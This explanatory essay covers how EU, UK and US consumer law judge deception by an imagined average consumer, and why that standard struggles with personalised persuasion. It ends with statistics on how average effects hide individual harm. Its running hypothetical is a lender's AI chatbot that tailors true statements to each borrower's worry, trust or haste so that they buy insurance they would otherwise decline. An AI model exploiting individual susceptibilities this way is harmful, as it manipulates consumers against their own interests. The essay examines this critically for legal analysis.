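# The average-consumer standard and AI influence tailored to individuals

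## How consumer law judges deception by a typical person

Consumer protection law forbids sellers to mislead consumers. To decide whether an advertisement, label or sales pitch is misleading, judges imagine how a typical buyer would read it and what that buyer would do next. They rarely ask the actual buyers. European Union and United Kingdom law calls this typical buyer the average consumer, and American law uses a similar standard, the reasonable consumer. Both standards date from a time when sellers mostly showed everyone the same message. An AI system that sells or recommends things can choose different wording for each person based on its likely effect on them, so it is no longer obvious whose typical reaction judges should imagine.

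### Where the average consumer came from

The usual wording of the average-consumer standard comes from a dispute about eggs. A German company, Gut Springenheide, sold them in packs marked "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and put a slip of paper in each pack praising the feed's effect on their quality. The six cereals made up 60% of the feed. In 1989 the local food office told the company to drop the description and the slip. The company sued and lost twice. The appeal judges thought a significant share of shoppers would believe the hens ate nothing but the six grains, and would expect special eggs as a result. In its next appeal, the company complained that those judges had called no expert to show that the pack misled anyone.

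The EU regulation behind the case allowed promotional statements on egg packs unless they were likely to mislead the purchaser. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked whether judges had to find out what real shoppers expected, by survey if necessary, or could treat "the purchaser" as a legal construct and settle the matter by interpretation alone. It also asked whether, if real shoppers counted, the informed shopper or the casual one should set the standard, and what percentage of them had to be misled.

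In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that national courts must judge whether a product claim is misleading by considering what an average consumer, someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", would expect of the product. The court calls these expectations "presumed", meaning that the judge attributes them to the consumer rather than measuring them. It noted that it had decided several earlier cases this way without commissioning a poll, and that national courts should generally be able to do the same. A national court in particular difficulty may still order a survey or an expert's report as guidance, and its own national law then determines what percentage of misled consumers is enough for a ban. The court left it to the German court to decide whether the egg marketing in the case was misleading.

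The average consumer, now central to consumer law, began as a limit on national consumer protection. In *Island or Ocean*, a study of the court's case law, Schebesta and Purnhagen (2020) trace the standard to the free movement of goods. A national ban on misleading packaging is also a trade barrier, since a product lawfully sold in one member state has to change its packaging to enter another. EU law allows such barriers only if they are proportionate. Whether a ban seems proportionate depends a good deal on how gullible one assumes shoppers are, since nearly any ban looks justified if they will fall for anything.

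*Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, written from a German point of view, describes the consumer imagined by German courts as a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" and objects that real Germans are nothing like that. This view of consumers led to disputes such as *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln eV v. Mars GmbH*, in which an association challenged a wrapper marked "10%" because the coloured part covered far more than a tenth of the surface and so, it argued, exaggerated how much extra the buyer got. The European Court of Justice (1995) held that the free movement of goods ruled out a national ban on packaging of this kind. In a later ruling, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the court allowed member states to ban a cosmetic with "lifting" in its name if the name misleads a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer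 about what the product does.

In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, a note on a recent ruling about cognitive biases, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) trace this line of thought to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* case. There the court preferred giving consumers information to prohibiting the practice, a policy that works for an average consumer who reads labels.

In 2005 the European Parliament and Council wrote the average consumer into a general statute, the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (UCPD), which replaced the member states' differing rules on unfair selling with a single set. Its recitals, the numbered reasons at the front, list its purposes as legal certainty, the removal of trade barriers and a high level of consumer protection. Recital 18 adopts the average consumer as the benchmark and adds: "The average consumer test is not a statistical test." Courts and authorities have to use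 their own judgement to determine the typical reaction. This is in slight tension with the egg ruling, in which the court had allowed for surveys and percentages, but only as a fallback. The UCPD is still in force, though the European Commission includes it among the consumer laws under review for digital fairness. The UK has kept very similar rules since leaving the EU, now in an Act of 2024.

### One advertisement, step by step

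The pay-television case *Canal Digital* is an ordinary example. According to Schebesta and Purnhagen, the company advertised a subscription price on television and online, but mentioned an additional charge less prominently or only after extra clicks on a banner.

A court starts by identifying the practice. The UCPD covers almost anything a trader does or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, so the advertisement counts, layout included. Some practices are unfair in all circumstances and appear on a blacklist, for example falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer. For those nobody needs to imagine a consumer at all. Splitting a price into a loud part and a quiet part is not on the list, so the court has to go on. It can treat the advertisement as a misleading action or a misleading omission.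 (The directive also has rules on aggressive practices, such as harassment, and a general clause against practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' choices.)

The court next chooses a reference person, the imagined person from whose perspective it judges the practice. A broadcast campaign reaches the general public, so the court uses the average consumer. If the company had aimed at a particular group, or had foreseeably affected only especially vulnerable people, the court would have used the average member of that group.

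The court then asks what this person would understand. Under the consolidated *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, an advertisement can mislead through its overall presentation, including about price, even if every statement in it is true. Hiding material information, or giving it unclearly or too late, is a misleading omission. In a television spot, for example, the trader can plead lack of time or space against a charge of omission, but not against a charge of misleading action. In *Canal Digital* the EU court also observed that television channels are offered in many different combinations, which leaves the consumer knowing much less than the seller and easily confused.

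Besides being misunderstood, the advertisement must be likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is a decision whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product or to use a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing. Lawyers call the required effect material distortion, which means that the practice impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision appreciably enough to change what they decide. The television subscription advertisement almost automatically meets this requirement, because the court treats price as in principle a determining factor in the average consumer's mind. The decision can be as small as visiting a shop or clicking through on a website, both examples in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Unfair commercial practices*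 (2025).

The court does not have to find a viewer who signed up by mistake, because it asks what the imagined person would have done otherwise. Under Article 11 of the directive, a court can order the trader to stop without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. Under Article 12, it can require the trader to produce evidence for factual claims. The British guidance states the point more directly, calling the average consumer "a notional construct" and adding that no evidence is needed that the practice affected real consumers.

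Judges use the same imagined person to decide both whether a message misleads and whether it would change a choice. It is less clear how they get from the description of that person to a verdict. Schebesta and Purnhagen looked for a method in the EU court's UCPD judgments and found no clear pattern. In some cases the judges mention the average consumer but actually check whether the information was accurate, complete and clear, which requires no theory of how people read. In others they reason about what consumers know or can handle technically. This flexibility probably helps the test survive, but it also means that a seller's data about how real people respond may never come up.

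### The American version

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, works from a much shorter statute, which simply declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. In the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a congressional committee, the Commission condensed earlier decisions into three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
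- the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- materiality, meaning that the representation, omission or practice is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about the product.

Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992 (Fair, 2019), and the FTC (2016) restated the same test in a later policy statement.

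The Commission would apply these elements to the television advertisement in much the same way. The prominent price is an express claim, the additional charge is information that the seller played down, and the Commission presumes that claims about cost are material. Fine print might not protect the company, because the Commission says it may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. As in Europe, the Commission need not show that the advertisement actually deceived anyone.

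The systems differ in how they treat evidence of what consumers understand. In the United States, the wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. For an implied claim, the Commission often determines the meaning from the advertisement itself, looking at the whole document and at which phrases appear next to each other. If that does not settle the meaning, the Commission requires outside evidence: expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys, or copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took from it. In *Leonard Porter*, it dismissed a complaint for lack of such evidence. The complaint alleged that buyers of unmarked craft products in Alaska would assume that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The staff had not shown that buyers assumed this, and the Commission declined to infer it from looking at the objects. The egg company's objection about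 the missing expert might have fared better before the Commission, though the Commission does not generally require outside evidence.

EU law has no comparable rule about which claims need proof from real readers. A national court may use a survey in a difficult case, under its own procedural law, and the UCPD does not set a share of consumers who must be misled. The FTC is somewhat more specific. It treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", even if most are not misled. The EU text refers to a typical reaction, which sounds stricter, but in an earlier case about cars advertised as new, the EU court asked whether the truth would have deterred "a significant number of consumers". It is hard to tell from the wording alone how much the two tests differ in their results.

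### What the standard is good for

Legislators and regulators stress that judging deception by a typical person makes the law more predictable. A company can ask its lawyer whether a draft label is misleading and get a usable answer before printing it. Because the EU has a common standard, the answer should be the same in every member state, although national judges apply the standard and can still disagree. The FTC similarly said that its 1983 letter was meant to create "a greater sense of certainty" about how it would use its powers.

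Enforcement is also cheap. A competitor or consumer association with standing under national law can ask a judge for an order against a leaflet, even before the campaign starts, without tracing customers or paying for a survey. If every case required proof of what a particular buyer believed, stopping many small deceptions would cost more than it was worth.

Judging deception by a typical person keeps sellers from being liable for every odd misreading, which even a scrupulously honest advertiser cannot prevent. The FTC quotes an older decision to illustrate this. A few people may believe that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but an American bakery does not deceive anyone by using the name. A claim is not deceptive just because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably.

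Despite these advantages, the benchmark gives less protection to consumers who are less circumspect than average. Hinrichs and De Hert explain that a practice is not unfair under the benchmark if it distorts only these consumers' choices, and they cite critics who see this as a shift away from protecting the weak. The special rule for vulnerable groups softens this effect. But as long as everyone sees the same pack or broadcast, some such line is hard to avoid, because any wording will confuse someone.

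### What the test takes for granted

Tailoring means choosing the content, form or timing of a message based on what the sender knows or infers about the individual who receives it. The television company would be tailoring if its sales chatbot mentioned the additional charge early to customers who seemed likely to ask about it, and late to those who seemed unlikely to notice. The average-consumer test is a population-level standard because it judges a practice by its effect on a typical person. Tests that average an effect over many people are also population-level standards, whether lawyers or engineers run them. These standards work under conditions that were so common in the age of packaging and broadcast that hardly anyone needed to state them.

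One condition is that many people receive the same message. The judge can then examine exactly what the public saw, and one ruling settles the matter for everyone. This condition is more practical than legal. In a case against the cable company UPC, which Schebesta and Purnhagen summarise, the EU court found that wrong information could be a misleading practice even though only one customer had received it. But that customer had been told something false, and a false statement is easy to judge whoever hears it. A true statement chosen because it would work on one particular listener is harder to judge, because the fault, if there is one, lies in the match between the words and the person.

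The test also needs an audience big enough to have a typical member, since people are typical only in comparison with others in their group. Max-EuP's *Commercial Practices, Misleading* (2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, calls identifying the target group crucial to deciding whether advertising is likely to deceive. The Danish pastry rule also depends on a group, because it excuses the seller when only a negligible part of those addressed misread the claim. When the seller addresses one person, that person is the whole audience, so there can be no unrepresentative segment.

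The last assumption is that the seller neither knows about nor uses a customer's unusual susceptibility, meaning an unusually strong response to a given form of influence. If so, it seems fair to ignore that susceptibility. The baker does not know which customers believe in Danish ovens and gains nothing by finding out. Hinrichs and De Hert report growing criticism that data-driven selling changes this, because it helps traders identify and exploit individual biases.

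Older law did take the individual listener into account. A footnote in the FTC's letter cites the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law of civil wrongs. Under the Restatement, a misrepresentation is material if a reasonable person would think it important, or if the speaker knows that this particular listener has "peculiarities" that will probably make it matter to them. The second condition was made for two people talking, where the speaker can see whom they are dealing with. The FTC left that condition in the footnote and based its general test on the reasonable consumer.

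## Whose perspective counts when every customer gets a different message

A seller who talks to one customer at a time can learn that customer's peculiarities and use them. A chatbot lets a company do this with thousands of customers at once. Suppose a lender offers personal loans through a chatbot. Near the end of each application, the chatbot also offers optional payment insurance, which covers the instalments if the borrower falls ill or loses their job. The lender has trained the chatbot on past conversations to pick whichever opening is most likely to end in a sale.

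Anna has mentioned redundancies at her firm, so the chatbot begins with the number of employers in her industry that cut staff last year. Ben has accepted every suggestion so far, and the chatbot tells him that the lender's advisers usually recommend cover for a loan of this size. Carla is typing one-word answers late in the evening, so it tells her she can add the cover with one tap and finish in under a minute.

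All of these statements are true. Anna, Ben and Carla can all see the price, the terms and a sentence explaining that the loan does not depend on the insurance. All three buy the insurance. Suppose each of them would have declined after a plain description, and also after either of the openings the other two received. Nobody could observe this about a real customer, but assuming it lets us consider whose perspective counts without also having to prove how a customer would have responded to a different message.

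### Why the average consumer would not be fooled

Under the UCPD, a judge uses the average consumer unless there is a reason to choose someone more specific. According to Strycharz and Duivenvoorde's *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (2021), courts generally expect this person to be sceptical of advertising, read all the information supplied and choose rationally on that basis. They would notice that Anna's redundancy figures concern a whole industry and, in Ben's place, would remember that the lender makes money from insurance. A one-tap button would not make them overlook the price. The judge would probably find nothing unlawful in any of the conversations, although all three customers bought something they would otherwise have refused.

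The chatbot sends each message to someone who differs from the average consumer in exactly the way that makes the message work. In *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing*, Duivenvoorde (2023) traces the average-consumer standard's difficulty with such messages to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's origins in mass-media marketing. Personalised marketing can pick out the situations in which a consumer is not informed, observant or circumspect.

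The average-consumer standard is also harder to apply when the text depends on the reader. A judge assessing a leaflet can keep the text fixed and imagine a different reader. But if the average consumer had applied for Anna's loan, the chatbot would have assessed that person too and might have opened with a different message. The judge can either imagine the average consumer reading Anna's message, which that person might never have received, or guess what the chatbot would have written to them in a conversation that never took place.

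### *Compass Banca* and the consumer with biases

One possible remedy is to make the average-consumer standard reflect how people actually make decisions. An Italian court raised this possibility in *Compass Banca*. When customers signed for a loan, the bank Compass Banca also gave them a contract for optional insurance that covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority, the AGCM, argued that this presentation exploited framing, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the options are presented. Customers widely believed that the loan and the insurance were inseparable.

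The AGCM wanted Compass Banca to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority found insufficient. In November 2019 the AGCM held that the bank had engaged in an aggressive commercial practice and fined it 4.7 million euros. In judging how serious the violation was, it stressed that people asking for loans typically need money quickly. The bank lost before a regional court in 2021 and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred five questions to the European Court of Justice.

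The first question was whether the definition of the average consumer should go beyond *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The Italian court pointed to research on bounded rationality, which studies how limited time, attention and knowledge lead people to depart from strictly rational choice. It suggested that consumers needed more protection because the risk of cognitive influence in modern markets was growing.

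Before the EU court's judgment of 14 November 2024, its adviser in the case, Advocate General Emiliou, argued that the average consumer was never *homo economicus*, since perfectly rational consumers would hardly need protection from distorted choices. The court did not mention *homo economicus*, but it reached a similar result through the familiar definition of the average consumer. Someone who is only "reasonably" well-informed knows only what one can reasonably expect them to know, and being only "reasonably" observant and circumspect leaves room for cognitive biases. The court recalled an earlier trademark case in which it had accepted that shoppers pay more attention to some kinds of goods than to others.

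But the existence of a bias does not in itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour. The court left that decision to national judges and kept the distinction between the average consumer and a very credulous or naive one.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update. They think it is new because the EU court recognized in general terms that biases can distort an average consumer's choices, whereas earlier rulings dealt with particular fields such as trademarks and food labels. They also think the threshold for proving unfairness is rather high, and expect national courts to disagree about when it is met. The EU court did not take up the Italian court's suggestion about modern markets or consider whether everyone might be vulnerable.

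The ruling helps some of the chatbot's customers more than others. Carla has the best case, because many borrowers are in a hurry by the end of an application and a judge could accept haste as a constraint on the average consumer. Ben's readiness to follow advice is harder to attribute to a typical borrower. Even a bias that everyone shares varies in strength, and the judge would assume that the average consumer has a typical amount of it, while the chatbot uses each appeal only on people who have more. The AGCM could speak of a widespread perception because Compass Banca gave its customers the same presentation of the insurance, whereas the chatbot's customers share no comparable perception.

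### Finding the group that a chatbot targets

Under Article 5(2)(b) of the UCPD, if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the judge considers the average member of that group. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde give the example of a television commercial shown just before a children's programme, which a court would judge by the average child watching. Under the FTC's 1983 letter on deception, the Commission similarly considers a reasonable member of the audience the seller targeted. A company that markets a cure to the terminally ill must account for their particular susceptibility to exaggerated claims. The rule can also reduce protection, since the Commission would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

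The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for signs of targeting in an advertisement's placement, language, product and context. One of its examples in *Unfair commercial practices*, from a business similar to the chatbot's, is an advertisement for a type of credit aimed at "sub-prime" borrowers, who have poor credit histories.

This targeted-group test would work fairly well if the lender's marketing department had sorted customers into segments and written a script for each. If one segment were people worried about their jobs, a judge could ask how the average member would react to the redundancy figures. Anna might still lose, because the CMA assumes that the average member of a targeted group is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, subject to the group's characteristics. A worried but careful borrower may well notice that the insurance is optional, so the judge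 would have to decide how much less careful worry makes the average member.

The chatbot doesn't need such segments. It may choose an opening based on a mixture of word choice, time of day, loan size and earlier answers, without any employee having defined a category called "worried". Duivenvoorde argues that the directive's alternatives to the average consumer essentially require an identifiable group whose members share the same characteristics and differ in them from the average consumer. Companies can easily avoid creating such a group by combining several traits. When software tests and adjusts messages person by person, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde think it may be impossible to establish that the company targeted a group at all. An authority would also have to work out how the group's average member would respond. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde cite the American legal scholar Lauren Willis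 on similar difficulties in US law.

EU law requires very large online platforms to publish a database of their advertisements, including the main parameters used to target groups. Duivenvoorde expects this to help authorities choose the right reference person, but the database does not cover marketing through a company's own channels, such as the lender's chatbot.

A judge could try to define the group afterwards, but the verdict would then depend on how narrowly the judge defined it. Anna belongs to the group of all the lender's applicants, to the smaller group from her industry, and to the few in that smaller group who brought up redundancies. The average member resembles her more as the group narrows. At the extreme, the group consists of everyone on whom the redundancy message works, so its average member is susceptible by definition. The directive does not specify how narrow a group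 may be, so the lender and the regulator would have reason to propose different ones.

### Vulnerability and what the lender could foresee

Article 5(3) of the UCPD applies when a practice is likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group whose mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity makes them particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product. The trader need not have targeted the group, but it must be reasonable to expect the trader to have foreseen the effect. The judge then assesses the practice from the perspective of the group's average member.

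Foreseeability may be the easiest of these conditions to meet in the lender's case. A newspaper advertiser can plausibly claim to know nothing about particular readers, but the lender built its chatbot to predict who would respond to what. Mocanu and Sibony (2023), in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, observe that detailed profiles allow traders to foresee with good accuracy which practices a consumer is likely to fall for. The UK test is explicitly objective, so the CMA asks what the trader could reasonably have foreseen, regardless of what it actually foresaw. The lender probably could not defend itself by saying that no employee had looked at Ben's conversation.

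The customers are harder to fit into the list of vulnerabilities. Ben comes closest, because his tendency to trust a lender's advisers could count as credulity. The CMA uses that word neutrally for people who are for any reason open to influence by certain claims, including people who believe green advertising more readily because they care about the environment.

Article 5(3) does not list fear of redundancy, which is Anna's situation, as a cause of vulnerability. The UK law adds a person's circumstances, and the CMA gives mourning, divorce and losing a job as examples. It would judge an advertisement for training courses aimed at people who have just lost their jobs from their perspective. Anna still has her job, so a judge would have to extend the example to people who fear losing theirs. Carla is only tired and in a hurry. The UK list is open-ended and its categories can combine, but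 a person who is vulnerable at eleven at night and fine the next morning hardly belongs to a group in the ordinary sense.

The European Commission has tried to loosen the EU test through interpretation. Its guidance of December 2021 described the list in Article 5(3) as incomplete and vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", so the same person might be susceptible to personalised persuasion online but much less so in a shop. Mocanu and Sibony recount that the Commission drew on a 2016 study, which treated vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on the market and the situation as well as the person. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, think the directive may be flexible enough for this reading but would prefer clearer wording in the directive itself, because the guidance is not binding.

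A broader definition of vulnerability makes the test more realistic, but if anyone can be vulnerable on a bad evening, a rule against targeting vulnerable consumers no longer has a fixed group to protect. Mocanu and Sibony contrast this with the EU's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. That ban can work because everyone agrees on who is a minor, but there is no comparable way to identify people who happen to be anxious or rushed.

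### When persuasion becomes pressure

A judge who found the right reference person would still need a reason to call the lender's conduct unfair. In the example, the lender has not lied or hidden any terms. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde note that the UCPD does not in principle require companies to disclose that they have personalised their marketing. Separate EU rules require companies to disclose personalised prices, but these customers all pay the same price.

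The ban on aggressive practices looks more promising, particularly its rule against undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde argue that knowing about a consumer's distress could give a company such a position. But the company must also apply pressure, which the EU court has described as something that makes consumers uncomfortable and confuses their thinking about the decision.

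They give the example of a taxi company that charges more to people in a hurry. The higher price alone does not put pressure on them, but a message warning that their phone battery is low and telling them to book immediately might. By that standard, one mention of a quick button would not amount to pressure on Carla, though five mentions before she could finish her application might. Anna could cite Article 9 of the directive, under which courts consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. General worry about redundancies may not be grave enough.

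That leaves the directive's general clause against practices that fall short of professional diligence. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde suggest that it could cover targeting impulsive consumers with products they are likely to regret buying, which describes Carla's purchase fairly well. But they add that someone must first establish that the company specifically targeted such a group, so the difficulty with groups arises again.

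Duivenvoorde later concluded that the UCPD needs an overall redesign. The European Commission's review of EU consumer law also concluded that the law was not effective or clear enough in dealing with commercial personalisation, according to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A real lender would face other laws as well, since the UCPD lets member states impose stricter requirements on financial services.

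### Can one person be a group?

The Commission makes a more radical suggestion in its 2021 guidance. In a passage on data-driven practices quoted by Mocanu and Sibony, it writes that the benchmark can be adjusted to the target group and, for a highly personalised practice, "even formulated from the perspective of a single person" who was subject to it. Mocanu and Sibony say this looks like a U-turn, because it invites judges to consider one person facing one personalised practice.

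The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets had already supported this idea in its 2020 guidance on protecting online consumers. In its view, an individual consumer can be the target group when a company personalises its marketing to the individual. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, writing shortly before the Commission's guidance appeared, doubted that this was compatible with the UCPD, because Article 5(2)(b) refers to a group. The EU court's *UPC* ruling brings Anna's one-to-one conversation within the directive, but it does not make Anna herself the standard for judging that conversation.

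When a group contains only Carla, she is its average member. But judges also presume that the average consumer is reasonably informed, observant and circumspect, and they have to decide how to apply that presumption to a group of one.

They could drop the adjectives and ask what the real Carla did and would have done. Her haste would then count in full. But the lender would also be responsible for any customer's strange misreading, even one that its system neither predicted nor used. Nobody could tell in advance whether a message was lawful. A baker would lose the old protection against customers who think Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

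Alternatively, judges could keep the adjectives and imagine a reasonably circumspect Carla. This Carla would slow down and read the terms, so judges would no longer consider the trait that the chatbot relied on. The real Carla would lose for much the same reason as under the ordinary test.

A third possibility is to give the imagined person the trait that the trader's system used and presume ordinary care in everything else. In Carla's case, that person would be in a hurry but otherwise sensible. This reading seems the most workable, because it holds the lender responsible only for the susceptibility it exploited. It also resembles the older American rule on misrepresentation, under which a speaker who knows a listener's peculiarities must take them into account. But a judge must be able to name the trait, and there may be no nameable trait if the chatbot picked Carla's message from many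 weak signals.

Scholars disagree about what the Commission meant. Terryn and Martos Marquez read the passage as allowing a practice to be assessed from the perspective of a single targeted person. Mocanu and Sibony read it more cautiously. They note that the Commission refers to "a single person", not to the targeted consumer herself, so a court could still consider in the abstract how one person would generally react to extreme personalisation. On this reading, Carla would not need to reveal anything about her character, but the court would need some idea of how people respond to highly tailored selling. Mocanu and Sibony think this could bring behavioural research into cases that judges used to decide by their own judgement alone.

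Either way, a national court can disregard the passage because the guidance is not binding. Terryn and Martos Marquez consider it uncertain how far judges can individualise the benchmark, especially when deciding what counts as undue influence. In the UK, the CMA's guidance lists only three reference persons: the general average consumer, the average member of a targeted group, and the average member of a vulnerable group. A British judge in Carla's case would therefore have to look for a group that she belongs to.

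### Detailed profiles and a deliberately rough standard

Mocanu and Sibony examine at length whether the law should build a portrait of each consumer as detailed as the trader's, and they do not recommend it. They call the trader's portrait a digital twin, an engineering term for a virtual copy of an object that is kept up to date with live data. A trader's digital twin of a consumer combines behaviour, preferences and inferences to predict and influence what that consumer will buy. It may include a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well different kinds of influence work on that individual. The lender's chatbot would be using something like this when it opened with advice for Ben and with speed for Carla.

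These portraits can be wrong. Mocanu and Sibony mention people who move to another EU country and still see offers for the place they left. The average consumer is inaccurate for a different reason, because it was never meant to be accurate. Mocanu and Sibony describe it as a kind of shield that spares courts from having to sort through facts about how people actually behave. A judge knows what the average consumer expects in the same way he or she knows the law, so neither side has to prove it.

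The lender also has a financial reason to keep learning about Ben, while the court has little reason to start. A trader who improves a customer's profile hopes to sell more, or to charge more for advertising that gets more clicks. A court earns nothing by learning more about consumers. Consumer disputes often involve too little money to justify hiring an expert, and a claimant who loses may have to pay for the other side's expert too.

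Mocanu and Sibony doubt that existing standards can do much against personalisation when businesses distinguish between consumers in so much more detail than the law does. Yet they do not think the law has to assess each consumer individually. A test that varied with each individual would no longer be a standard, and it could not harmonise the law across the EU. They note that national courts already seem to imagine rather different average consumers. The gap in detail between business practice and the law is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it does not show which rule to change.

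This distinction is sensible. Speed limits protect drivers without anyone measuring each driver's reflexes, and a rule about how lenders may sell insurance could protect Carla without anyone modelling how she behaves in the evenings. The AGCM's demand in *Compass Banca* was similarly general, since requiring seven days between two signatures would slow down every borrower, hurried or not. Mocanu and Sibony expect evidence about harmful personalisation to enter the law in general forms too, such as new entries on the UCPD's blacklist or presumptions about what harms average and vulnerable consumers. In 2023, they acknowledged that this evidence was still somewhat scant.

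## How an average effect can hide harm to individuals

Evidence about selling practices usually comes from trials, in which researchers compare people who received a message with people who did not. A trial measures the average effect, which is the mean change the message causes across everyone who receives it. That average can be tiny even if the message strongly affected a few people, or zero if it changed many decisions in opposite directions that cancel out.

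### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

Anna bought payment insurance after the lender's chatbot mentioned redundancies in her industry. To know whether that opening changed her decision, one would have to know both what she did after reading it and what she would have done after a plain description. Write Y(m,x) for the outcome when person x receives message m, counting a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0, and Y(0,x) for the outcome without the message. The individual effect is the difference:

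τ(m,x) = Y(m,x) − Y(0,x)

The effect is 1 if the message persuades someone to buy who otherwise would not have, −1 if it puts off someone who would have bought, and 0 if it makes no difference. An effect of 1 means only that the message changed Anna's decision. It did not necessarily harm her, since she may be glad to have the insurance.

Anna can live through only one of the two situations. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and gives the example of a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can test the child at the end, but nobody can learn what the same child would have scored after spending that year on the standard programme.

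Statisticians get around the problem by estimating the average effect instead of each person's effect. This average is E[τ(m,X)], where X is a person picked at random and E means the average over the population. An average of differences equals the difference between two averages, so researchers can measure the purchase rate with the message on some people and the rate without it on others. Assigning people at random makes the two groups comparable. Holland notes that an official choosing one reading programme for a whole state would want this average. But if effects vary widely, the average "may be irrelevant" to a particular child, however carefully researchers estimate it.

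### What matching adds

Suppose the lender's customers fall into three equally large types: worried, trusting and hurried. Each of the chatbot's three openings raises purchases by 12 percentage points among one type and does nothing for the other two. (The effect on a type is the average of τ over its members.)

| Opening | Worried | Trusting | Hurried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy figures | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
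| Advisers' recommendation | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| One-tap purchase | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

A researcher who tests each opening on a cross-section of customers finds that it raises purchases by 4 points on average. If the chatbot always recognises the customer's type, it raises purchases by 12 points. A regulator who objected only to openings with an average effect above 5 points would approve all three.

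The general rule behind this example is an inequality:

E[max over m of τ(m,X)] ≥ max over m of E[τ(m,X)]

The left side is the average effect when the seller picks the best message for each person. The right side is the average effect when the seller sends everyone the single message that works best on average. The left side can never be smaller, because a seller who can choose for each person could still send everyone that single message, and would switch only for people on whom another works better.

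The gap is zero when one message works at least as well as any other for every person, even if people respond to it very differently. Suppose the redundancy figures raised purchases by 20 points among worried customers and by 5 among the rest, and no other opening did better with anyone. The lender would gain nothing from matching openings to customers. Li and Brunskill (2026) write in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* that varied effects are necessary but not sufficient for personalisation to help.

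The left side also assumes that the seller knows how each person would respond. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) considers a similar ideal in medicine, in which every patient gets whichever treatment works better for them, and treats it as an upper limit on what doctors can achieve using the traits they record. In the lender's case, a chatbot that recognised the right type 60% of the time would gain 7.2 points instead of 12, and guessing at random would bring the gain back to 4.

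*Personalized Assignment to One of Many Treatment Arms* (2023) shows in a statistical model that, as the number of options grows, the chance of picking the best one for each person shrinks towards zero, but the assignment rule still captures a fixed share of the possible gain over random assignment. A seller with many messages may therefore gain from tailoring them even if it rarely finds the best one for each customer.

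An average can still show the full 12-point effect of tailoring if researchers randomly assign customers either to the matching chatbot or to a plain description. They find only 4 points when they test each opening separately from the software that decides who receives it.

### A large effect on a few people

Suppose one opening raises the purchase rate by 50 percentage points among 2% of customers and has no effect on anyone else. Its average effect is 1 percentage point, so if 10% of customers buy without it, 11% buy with it.

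Researchers often work out how many people they need to detect such a difference with a rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*. For a yes-or-no outcome, each group needs roughly

n = 16 · p(1−p) / δ²

people, where δ is the difference between the two purchase rates and p is their mean. The number 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. It is a rounded figure. In the fuller formula in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), these error rates give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

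With rates of 10% and 11%, p is 10.5% and the trial needs about 15,000 people per group. If the researchers could recruit only the responsive 2%, the rates would be 10% and 60%, and about 15 people per group would be enough. A rule of thumb might be unreliable for such small groups, but MRC CBU's published table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* also gives 15.

Researchers who knew which trait distinguishes the responsive customers, but had to recruit from the general public, would need about 750 people per group to find 15 of them. That is a twentieth of the number they would need without knowing the trait. The lender might discover the trait in its conversation logs, but an authority that sees only sales totals would have to run the larger trial.

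Even the large trial would not show that the effect is concentrated in a few people. About 1,500 people would buy in the group without the opening and 1,650 in the group with it, but the totals would be the same if the opening had made every customer slightly more likely to buy. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates the problem with four graphs that all have an average effect of 0.1. The effect is constant in one graph, varies a little in another and a lot in a third, and the last shows occasional large effects.

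### When the trial shows no change

Suppose 30% of customers buy with the opening and 30% buy without it. The natural conclusion is that the opening does nothing, but the figures do not establish that. Every customer belongs to one of four groups:

- A, who buy either way;
- P, whom the opening persuades, so they buy only with it;
- D, whom the opening deters, so they buy only without it;
- N, who never buy.

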